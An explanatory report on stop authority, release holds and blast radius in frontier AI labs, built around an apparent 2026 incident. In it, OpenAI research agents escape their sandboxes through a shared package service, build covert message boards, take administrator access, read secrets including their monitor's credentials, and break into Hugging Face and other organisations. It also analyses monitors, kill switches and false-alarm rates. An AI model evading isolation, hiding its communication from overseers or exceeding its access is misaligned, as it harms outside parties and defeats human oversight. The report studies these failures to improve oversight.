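# Release holds and stop authority in AI development: what they cost and what makes them work

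## What holds, stop authority and blast radius are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, whether or not it has been released. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work on each of these models for months before customers see it. During that time they can delay the start of training, halt a training run, shut down an experiment, or keep a finished model off the market. Companies do these things for many reasons, including bugs, budgets and rivals' launch dates. This report is about stopping for safety, which a developer does when it suspects that a model could cause serious harm or cannot yet show that the model won't.

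For several years, outsiders knew of these powers mainly from company policy documents, but in 2026 developers began using them publicly. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training, and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. These two acts apply at different stages of a model's development.

### Where a developer can step in

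OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Using six stages instead makes it easier to see what a stop does. These stages overlap because developers test models during training and again after release, and may send a model that staff already use back for more training.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict how a very large body of text continues. A hold keeps the run (one continuous job on the developer's computers) from starting. A stop ends the run partway, leaving a saved copy of the half-trained model on disk and freeing the machines. The model usually isn't acting in the world at this point, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives one reason for a hold or stop in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025):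 the model may be gaining worrying abilities while the developer still lacks the security to keep thieves from copying it. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said that no safety incident had prompted the decision, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the next stage, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards it for succeeding. Many of these tasks now involve running code or using other tools over many steps, which makes the model an agent, so a stop at this stage interrupts actions as well as learning. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally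 this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases, and OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet match their rigour. Even a looser version would change the default, because developers would have to justify continuing a run.

Evaluation means measuring what the model can do, including dangerous things. Testers often use a version that rarely refuses requests, because refusals would hide its abilities. A hold keeps a test from starting until the surroundings are secure, and a stop ends the test. The need for these controls became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. But holding up evaluations also delays the evidence on which every other hold depends.

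Internal use begins when employees put the model to practical work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's policy, the company's staff can then give the model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal infrastructure. A hold keeps the model in its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a stop takes away a tool that colleagues may already rely on. Some developers treat internal use as a separate gate from release. The Google DeepMind policy that METR examined requires a review before large-scale internal deployment of models that pass the company's threshold for automating machine-learning research.

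In a limited release, a chosen group outside the company gets access. Microsoft's policy, for instance, allows for sharing a model first with defined groups of trusted users. A hold at this stage prevents access from expanding to more people, and a stop withdraws it from a list of known customers. General release opens the model to everyone, and a release hold postpones it. After general release, stopping means withdrawing a product that people rely on, and perhaps replacing it with a weaker one. The developer can do this only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, nobody can recall the copies.

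### The vocabulary

A *hold* is a decision that a model or run may not pass to its next stage until it meets a stated condition. Similarly, a builder may not close up a wall until an inspector has approved the wiring inside it. The condition distinguishes a hold from an ordinary delay, because the builder knows what would end the wait. The term is also used in rocket launches, where the countdown can stop at a planned or unplanned hold while the launch director asks each team whether it is "go" or "no go".

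A *pause* is a temporary halt to something already under way, such as a lifeguard clearing the pool when there is thunder. News reports use "pause" and "hold" loosely, but one announcement can contain both. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of RL aimed at deployment and also placed its largest frontier run on hold.

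*Stop authority* is the recognised right, with the technical means, to halt a run, an experiment or a release. The emergency handle in a train carriage gives every passenger this authority. Passengers need both the right and the means, because without a handle they can only complain, and if they are unsure of their right to pull it, they may hesitate for fear of a fine. Hazardous industries such as offshore drilling and construction have long used stop-work rules that let any worker who sees an immediate danger halt the job without fear of punishment. The person closest to the danger is often the first to notice it, and is often junior.

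The control that stops an AI run is software. OpenAI announced one version in *Control Room* in November 2026, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, a central service gives it an ID number. Each time the job needs output from a model, it passes that number to the software that runs the model, which checks with the central service whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system has the service mark the number as terminated, and the software then refuses all further requests. This takes at most 35 seconds, and the delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions. If the central service breaks down, every request fails. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the model because research code is scattered and changes constantly, and a safety mechanism inside that code would be easy to lose.

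CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when the instruction arrives, after someone or something has noticed a problem and decided to act on it. OpenAI has not published independent test results, or said how often it has used the system or how often a false alarm set it off. The research program may also keep running after the stop, cut off from the model. Refusing new output does not recall messages the agent has already sent or delete files it has already copied.

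*Restart authority* is the right to approve resuming what someone has stopped. On a train, a passenger can pull the emergency handle, but the crew or control centre decides whether the train moves again. It makes sense to separate the two rights because a needless stop wastes time, while a mistaken restart puts everyone back in the danger that prompted the stop. So a company can let many people stop a run but only a few restart it.

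*Blast radius* means the systems, credentials, data, outside parties and dependent work that could be affected if a run misbehaves or if someone stops it. Stopping a run can cause harm too, just as a circuit breaker tripped by a faulty kettle protects the rest of the house but lets the freezer on the same circuit thaw. The phrase comes from explosives. Engineers who run large computer services borrowed it for the share of machines or customers that one failure can take down. They keep that share small by splitting a service into separate compartments and trying each change on a few machines first.

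Unlike a faulty software update, an AI agent may look for a way out of its compartment if getting out helps with its task. Its blast radius can therefore grow during the run, and a list of permissions written at the start may understate it.

### What companies have promised in writing

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI company will test its models for severe risks, which safeguards it will apply, and what it will do if those fall short. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing such policies that September. Sixteen companies committed to the practice at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR could compare twelve published policies. The policies all aim to keep risk at an "acceptable level", though METR noted in a footnote to the March 2025 edition of its comparison that nobody agrees on what level that is.

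Most of these policies rest on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. The company said that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

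METR lists "conditions for halting" among the common elements of the policies. Nine of the twelve companies have conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. In the March edition, the counts were eight and seven; xAI and NVIDIA account for the increase. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft are on both of METR's lists. Naver, Amazon and xAI are only on the deployment list, Magic and NVIDIA are only on the development list, and Cohere is on neither.

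These counts show that most of these companies accept in principle that they might have to stop, but they are weak evidence on whether any of them would. METR records whether a policy contains some language on halting, and that language varies enormously. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and must pause work on the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. NVIDIA refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but the passage METR quotes does not explain what would make a pause necessary. xAI's criteria for deployment include a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Anyone with the results can check that criterion, but a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would meet it.

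The thresholds are also less suited to emergencies caused by something a model has done, because most of them concern what a model is able to do. In September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to IT之家.

Some of the texts that METR compared are already out of date. Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, so the pause commitments in METR's comparison come from a superseded document. OpenAI has added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a section on detecting and responding to critical safety incidents. OpenAI (2026) says it describes how the company's practices line up with new rules in California and the European Union, and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.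 In August, OpenAI said it was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because, as Constantin reports, it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

Critics have noted that a company can rewrite its own conditions for stopping. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) regard thresholds as one of the few mechanisms that might lead a developer to refuse a release. They therefore object to developers both choosing the thresholds and judging whether a model has crossed them, and they point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own safety. The case of Astra partly supports their objection. The threshold did have an effect, but OpenAI controlled every step of applying it. The company set the threshold, decided that the model had met it, and specified the stronger safeguards for release.

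### Four trade-offs

The most obvious drawback of these controls is delay. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases, and it has described its training pause as a competitive disadvantage, accepted without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to comparable standards. The controls also restrict research, though less visibly. OpenAI now says frontier training should run without live internet access, and every research job that involves an agent needs an approved safety case, so an experiment that depends on the open web has to wait or change.

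Closer monitoring also reveals embarrassing incidents. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that monitored less would presumably find fewer incidents, but it would not obviously be safer.

The danger to weigh against these costs is that controls exist on paper but nobody knows who may use them or what a run can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI had monitoring tools but was not running them on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

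## Who can stop a run, and what happens when that is unclear

Because monitoring was missing, nobody at OpenAI watched the break-in happen. But in the six weeks before it, people at the company noticed parts of the problem three times, and the runs still either carried on or soon restarted. Those weeks are a better guide to stop authority than the break-in, because somebody could have acted then.

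A rule that anyone may stop a run answers only the first of these questions:

- Who may stop it? The candidates include the researcher who started the run, the engineer on call that night, a senior manager and a monitoring program.
- How much evidence do they need?
- How quickly must they decide?
- If nobody answers the alarm, does the run continue or stop?
- What tool do they stop it with, and does it work on every kind of run?
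- Who may start the run again, and what must they see first?
- What happens to someone who stops a run that turns out to be harmless?

The standard of evidence for stopping a run probably matters more than who can stop it, although the latter gets most of the attention. If people with the right to stop a run must first prove that it is dangerous, they will let most doubtful runs continue. They will stop most of them if they must instead prove that a run is safe before it continues. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single national effort to build very advanced AI, would let both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause. Including both makes sense because staff see the logs first and leaders can see across teams.

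### What staff knew from May to July

Almost everything public about these decisions comes from OpenAI, which published a long *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter essay on 26 August. Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, also spent six days at the company. But their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), set out to explain what the agents did, not what OpenAI's staff decided. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, but they give their dates as 26 June to 13 July. Late May and the response of 19 July fall outside both periods, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

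In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the training tasks were supposed to keep each agent off the internet and apart from other agents. The agents got around both restrictions by misusing a shared internal service that supplies software packages. The notes they left each other there grew into a message board, and by 26 May they had used the service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of disallowed internet access around the same time.

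The team therefore knew that a restriction had failed. OpenAI does not name the team, or say whether its members had the right to stop a training run or whom they told. Nobody in May could have known that one of these models would later attack another company, and it would be unfair to judge the team as if they had, but they could already see that an agent had gone online without permission.

Letting a training run continue also differs from letting a test continue, because training changes the model. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during the run. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that had trained while the first board existed. A stop in May might have kept the model from learning the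 habit, which a stop in July could only interrupt.

The next chance came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, meaning that something was checking the machines on OpenAI's research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the package service to leave messages for each other and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

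This was the clearest stop decision of the incident. The alarm was correct, the right people investigated it, and they learned much of what was happening. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Perhaps the agents were taking a hacking test, so traffic that looked like hacking seemed normal.

It is unclear whether the on-call staff made the decision. OpenAI writes that they "advised", while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says they determined that the evaluation did not need to stop. If they only advised, someone else made the final decision, and OpenAI doesn't identify that person.

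Here, too, some of the evidence that now looks damning came out later. The agents had gained administrator access to the package service on the evening of 26 June, a day before the advice, but OpenAI doesn't say that the responders knew this. They did know that agents were communicating through an unapproved channel and probing a network they should not have been probing. Whether that should have been enough depends on the standard of evidence, and OpenAI had not yet written one for this kind of behaviour.

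On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded and crashed the package service. The next day responders found signs that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and brought up a rebuilt version within hours. Cybersecurity evaluations must also have stopped, because OpenAI records that they resumed on 7 July.

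OpenAI did stop the evaluations, but it restarted them too soon. Responders had fixed the hole in the service, but no one had established why agents kept trying to get through it, and shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board, although the responders of 27 June had identified one and another team had seen it in May. If these accounts are all correct, the earlier findings either never reached the leaders or reached them in a form that hid their importance. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart.

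During the intrusion into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, stop authority at OpenAI had no effect because nobody who held it knew there was anything to stop. Hugging Face could detect the attack and defend its own servers, but it could not halt the runs the attack came from. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe.

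OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about odd activity involving credentials for the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's own credentials, took full control of a machine and created a new administrator account. Staff had no reason at the time to connect the alert with Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, when credentials they had found turned out to match ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

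Shutting everything down took longer still. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and of models derived from it. But staff can shut down only the copies they know about, and on 29 July the company found one more saved version from the same family still running and shut it down.

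OpenAI seems to have been undecided about how much its staff should have seen. Its technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have". The second version is fairer for 27 June and for the restart on 7 July, when staff had good evidence. Whether it is fairer for late May depends on what the team was allowed to do, which is still unknown.

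### The 30-minute rule and the other repairs

OpenAI announced its main fix on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it sends its highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

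The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the staff in effect asked whether the activity was serious enough to justify a stop. With the rule in place, they would have had to ask whether the alarm was false. It plainly wasn't, since they had traced it to real activity by agents, so the same evidence would have led to a stop.

The rule would also have helped on 19 July. If the 12:03 alert had started a 30-minute clock, the deadline would have passed at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule also helps settle disagreements among the three teams. If one team thinks an alarm is false and another is unsure, they haven't conclusively shown that it is false, so the run should pause.

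All this assumes that the alerts would have been severe enough to trigger the rule, which OpenAI wrote for its misalignment monitoring and which applies only to the most serious alerts. Both alerts came from an ordinary security tool. One was about a port sweep and the other about unusual requests involving credentials. The rule would not have applied in late May, when people noticed the problem without an alert. For cases like that, OpenAI promised a separate escalation procedure that would also cover misbehaviour spotted by employees.

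Thirty minutes may also be too long. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging the activity, and responders then have another 30 minutes to clear it, so an hour can pass before anyone has to pause the run. During the intrusion, the agents first got secrets out of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and had posted live credentials to their message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. A responder may pause a run sooner, and OpenAI says paged staff have the option to end an experiment. But a deadline tends to become the normal time for a decision, and this one suits the pace of human investigators better than the pace of the agents they are investigating.

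OpenAI has given two estimates of how early its improved monitoring would have caught the July agents. In August it said the system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In October it replayed the recorded activity, and the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had studied this incident closely and used what it learned to make its monitoring better at finding the same kinds of behaviour, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be. Someone would also have had to act on an early page, which nobody did on 27 June.

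The September incident, when a model in training got onto the internet, was a fairer test of the system because the designers had not seen it in advance. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a responder was reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In July, more than eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first stopped run. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 18 minutes covers only the time until someone looked at the alert, not the time until the run was stopped. Even so, the improvement is large.

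In August, the paging and the 30-minute expectation were in place, but the rules about who could stop or restart work were still only planned. In the technical report, OpenAI lists its reforms of incident response under the heading "Changes made", although the text below is mostly in the future tense. The company was developing a framework to sort alarming behaviour by severity and set a response for each level. It also planned to specify which teams must take part and to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures and approve a restart.

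OpenAI also promised two pieces of software. One would let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of task, agent or workload. The other would end an evaluation automatically if the people it paged didn't respond within a short time. The 30-minute rule relies on somebody being awake to see the page, so without the second tool, a run would continue if the page went to a phone on silent.

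The tool for stopping runs arrived in November as Control Room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that the monitoring system may stop a job on its own, depending on how severe the problem is. That brings OpenAI much closer to its stated goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. It still differs from the automatic shutdown promised in August, which would also apply to doubtful alarms that nobody had answered.

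Control Room also had gaps when it launched. According to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the system has a rule of refusing every request when the service itself fails, but at first the rule covered only research on frontier models, with the rest due to follow within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that staff have launched outside the system, which is necessary because an unregistered job has no number to cancel it by.

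OpenAI has also changed how it restarts work. After the July incident, it reviewed its suspended research one workload at a time to decide what could safely resume. In a separate case involving a model built for long tasks, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place, before letting staff use it again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. These results are much better evidence than OpenAI had on 7 July, when it knew it had closed one gap but little about whether the agents would look for another.

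In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* added that the company tracks signs of misalignment throughout RL and uses them in deciding whether a run should continue. Counting these signs helps provide evidence, but a company still needs a named person who must act when the count rises.

### Most alarms will be false

Pausing by default may seem expensive, because most alarms from monitors for rare events are false. The following example uses invented numbers.

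Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 runs a day and 1 run in 100,000 is truly dangerous. That makes 0.1 dangerous runs a day, or one every ten days. If the monitor catches 90% of them, it raises 0.09 true alarms a day. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless runs, which is a very low error rate. Nearly all of the 10,000 runs are harmless, so this produces about 5 false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are real is then

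0.09 / (0.09 + 5) ≈ 1.8%.

The staff would see one real alarm every eleven days, with about 55 false ones in between. An engineer who dismissed every alarm would be right 98% of the time, and would probably get a reputation for sound judgement. Leaving the decision to a responder's sense of what is likely is therefore risky, because after a few weeks of false alarms the sensible guess is always that this one is false too.

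Suppose that each of the 10,000 runs lasts all day, and that each alarm pauses only the run that set it off, for one hour. Five false alarms would lose 5 of the day's 240,000 run-hours, or about 0.002%. If each alarm paused every run instead, the same five alarms would lose five hours out of 24, or about 21%. The monitor is equally unreliable in both cases. The default loses little work because one run can be stopped while the other 9,999 continue.

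With 1.8% of alarms real, the developer makes about 57 pauses for every dangerous run it interrupts. Pausing by default is therefore worthwhile if stopping a dangerous run prevents more harm than losing 57 run-hours would cause. The harm from the break-in at Hugging Face would easily exceed that.

The false-alarm rate in the example is for the monitoring system as a whole. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system with several layers. The first layer consists of detectors that take little compute and look at activity inside the model. OpenAI accepts some false alarms from them in order to miss less, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A second AI model then reviews what the agent wrote and did, and an investigating agent looks into anything the reviewer flags. Frontier RL runs skip the first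 layer and go straight to the reviewer. To continue the invented example, a reviewer that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs would produce 500 flags a day, far too many for people to handle. If the investigator correctly dismissed 99% of those, 5 would remain.

Each layer can also miss a dangerous run. If each of two successive layers catches 95% of the dangerous runs that reach it, together they catch only about 90%. OpenAI guards against this at the first layer by also sending the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the detectors passed as harmless.

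The 90% catch rate in the example may be too high. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks escaped every time, and the monitoring reliably caught only 8 of the 40. Anthropic designed these attacks specially for the test, so the results don't measure how often the monitoring catches ordinary misbehaviour. But if the catch rate in the example fell from 90% to 50%, the developer would miss a dangerous run every 20 days instead of every 100. The responders would hardly notice the change from the number of alarms, because they would still get about five a day.

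An hour's pause in a large training run can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. A developer might reasonably want better evidence before stopping such a run than before stopping a small test, although the large run may also be more dangerous.

The other weak point is that stopping one run may not remove the danger. In July the agents in separate evaluations shared tools, credentials and discoveries, so pausing the first run to raise an alarm would have left the others with everything it had posted. Responders had to stop the runs and also disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The same Axios report describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. Something like this range seems necessary so that a responder can start with the smallest stop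 that might work and widen it if the investigation shows that the runs are connected.

### Why people don't use the authority they have

Older industries have given everyone the right to stop work, with very different results. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean drilling rig working for BP, lost control of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, and eleven people died. Everyone on board had the authority to stop the job. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, then the federal regulator, concluded in its 2011 investigation report that the crew's failure to stop work after several hazards and warnings had contributed to the blowout.

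A few hours before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew tested whether the well was sealed. Pressure built up in the drill pipe, a sign that it wasn't, but they explained the reading away as harmless and continued work. *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the disaster, found that neither BP nor Transocean had a procedure for interpreting this test or had formally trained its people to interpret it. The crew had the right to stop, but there was no agreed reading at which they had to. Something similar happened at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff correctly identified strange behaviour but had no rule for interpreting it.

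Fear may also have played a part. The commission cites a survey of the rig's crew from a few weeks earlier, in which 46% thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey suggests that many of the crew doubted the promise behind the policy, though it can't show that fear kept any particular person quiet that night.

It was also unclear who was in command of the rig. According to the US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation, one manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the ship's master took over in an emergency. When the explosions came, command did not pass immediately to the master, who asked the manager for permission to activate the system that would disconnect the rig. An arrangement like this may look clear on paper, but it depends on both people recognising at the same moment that the emergency has begun.

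US offshore safety rules adopted in 2013 give everyone a protected right to stop work and require anyone who receives a stop instruction to comply immediately. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides the danger is over, and someone must record that decision in writing. OpenAI has published no comparable record for its restart on 7 July.

Workers on Toyota's assembly line have a cord within reach, and they routinely pull it when they see a defect or fall behind. The first pull lights a signal and calls a team leader, and the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area. The line then stops automatically unless the leader has solved the problem. Jeffrey Liker explains in *The Toyota Way* (2004) that the line is also divided into segments with a few cars between them, so one segment can stop for several minutes before neighbouring segments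 run out of work.

In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, Kazuhiro Mishina reports that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, and workers need little courage to make one. Workers also get constant practice and see every day that a colleague comes to help when they pull. On a drilling rig, stops are rare and expensive, and someone's first use of the authority may also be the one that matters most.

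OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same basic design as Toyota's cord: an alarm goes off, someone has a short time to investigate, and work stops unless they clear it. But an agent, unlike a half-assembled car, keeps acting during the investigation. That is a reason to cut the agent's access as soon as the alarm goes off and investigate afterwards, at least where a pause causes little disruption. Toyota's line also stops if the team leader never arrives, a feature OpenAI had not yet built in August.

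OpenAI's August plan does not explicitly promise to protect people who stop a run wrongly. The 30-minute rule gives responders some cover, since an engineer who pauses a harmless run after failing to clear an alarm has done what the company expects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would go further, with formal ways to dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The people most exposed are those who see something odd before any alarm has gone off, because they can justify a stop only by their own judgement. The team that noticed the agents online in late May was in that position, and it would have needed to know that the company would back it even if the agents turned out to be doing no harm.

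## Knowing what a run can reach before something goes wrong

Even with the company's backing, the team in May would have had to decide what to switch off. Many runs shared the package service that agents were misusing, so stopping one run would have left the service open and the agents' notes in place. To decide how much to stop, people need to know the run's blast radius, which includes both what it could affect if it misbehaves and what would break if they stopped it or switched off anything else with it.

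Companies often discover dependencies only when something fails. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command at Facebook cut the connections between the company's data centres, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. The company said the failure also disabled many of the internal tools engineers would normally have used to fix it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by shutting off a network that its monitoring system or incident team also needs.

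The harm a run could do can be much larger or smaller than the disruption caused by stopping it. A minor test with a route to the internet may be dangerous, but if nobody is waiting for its results, responders can stop it on slight suspicion. Switching off a server that distributes software stalls every job that depends on it, even though the server may do nothing dangerous by itself.

### Why "no internet access" can be false

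Suppose a developer lets run A reach only a package server, which supplies software, and a log store, where staff keep records of what runs do. The package server downloads any software it doesn't have from the internet. Runs B and C use the same package server, and all three runs can save files on it. Run B also has a password for the company's code repository.

| What run A can reach | How | Direct or indirect |
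|---|---|---|
| Package server | Permission from the developer | Direct |
| Log store | Permission from the developer | Direct |
| The internet | The package server fetches things from it on request | Indirect |
| Runs B and C | They read files that A leaves on the package server | Indirect |
| Code repository | B has the password and may act on a file from A | Indirect |

A can reach the internet indirectly through the package server, which fetches approved software from the internet on request. Someone who checked only A's permissions would miss this route and write "no internet access" on its form, because the internet isn't among A's direct entries. The form would be wrong even if the server worked perfectly. A security flaw in the server would widen the route from approved software to anything online.

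Engineers can find the indirect entries by drawing a diagram. Each run, server and store is a point, and an arrow goes from one point to another if the first can send or change something the second will use. Run A's reach is every point that a chain of arrows from A leads to, however long the chain. In this example, one chain goes from A to the package server to the internet, and another goes from A to the package server to B to the code repository.

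Shared services quickly lengthen the list of what a run can reach indirectly. If 200 runs use one package server and one of them has permission to browse the web, the other 199 may be able to reach the web through it, even if their forms correctly state that they have no permission to go online.

An arrow shows only that a route exists. Run A may never look for it, and run B may not use anything A leaves on the server. The full list therefore overstates the danger, and a developer that treated every entry as equally likely would never run anything. After an alarm, the full list is the right one to check, because there is then reason to think that a run is looking for routes.

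Engineers can also use the diagram to see what work a stop would disrupt if they add the jobs waiting for each run. Suppose run D is due to test the model that A is training. Stopping A leaves D with nothing to test. Switching off the package server as well stalls B and C, although nothing has gone wrong in either.

### What OpenAI's agents reached

OpenAI's research network in 2026 resembled this example. Each run worked in its own container, a walled-off computing space, and OpenAI had not enabled internet access for many of them. But many runs used the same credential for the package service, which OpenAI's technical report describes as a deliberate choice. The agents that started the first message board in May used the credential OpenAI had given them and didn't have to break into anything. Someone drawing the arrows that spring could therefore have found the link between the runs.

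The package service was itself allowed online, but only to download software, as OpenAI explains in its August essay. *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's first public account, called the test environment "highly isolated". OpenAI later added that the environment gave models no direct internet access. That is accurate for direct permissions, but the agents took an indirect route.

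After the package service crashed in early July, OpenAI took the shared credential away from new runs, but this did not keep the runs separate for long. They still shared the service, and by 8 July agents had built a second message board that didn't depend on that credential.

Agents could also leave things on the service that outlasted their runs. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left in a part of the service open to anyone, and used them to regain administrator access. Another run had stored its own software under the name of a trusted program. A job that requested the trusted program could have received the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other job did. A run's reach therefore includes future jobs that use the same storage.

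At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production workers, which are programs that serve datasets on the company's live site. They also took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines, so a list made at the start of what they could reach would have been badly wrong by the end.

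The figure of 41 measures how far the agents got inside the company, not how much damage they did. Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but said the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The harm to an outside party also includes the work of cleaning up. California's lawsuit alleges that Hugging Face had to focus its security team on repairs for two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

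By late July, OpenAI had counted four accounts on four other services that the agents accessed as part of the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one account to relay traffic and prepare files and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. They also broke into a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and worked from there. Modal says its own platform remained secure.

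Nobody could have named these organisations in a record before the test. A run with a route to the internet could harm anyone with a leaked password or an unprotected application. In practice, there are too many outside parties to list, so closing the route is more useful than trying to name them all.

### The notices to more than 100 organisations

The Hugging Face incident was one of many. OpenAI has been searching its records of past training and evaluation runs, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations about what its agents had done on their websites or services, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

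This figure is the number of organisations that received a notice, and many of them may not have suffered a break-in. OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. It also sends one in doubtful cases, such as when it can't tell whether the data was meant to be public. The cases range from using exposed credentials to "agent spam", OpenAI's term for agents posting on other people's websites. A notice does not establish that an agent saw private information or compromised a system.

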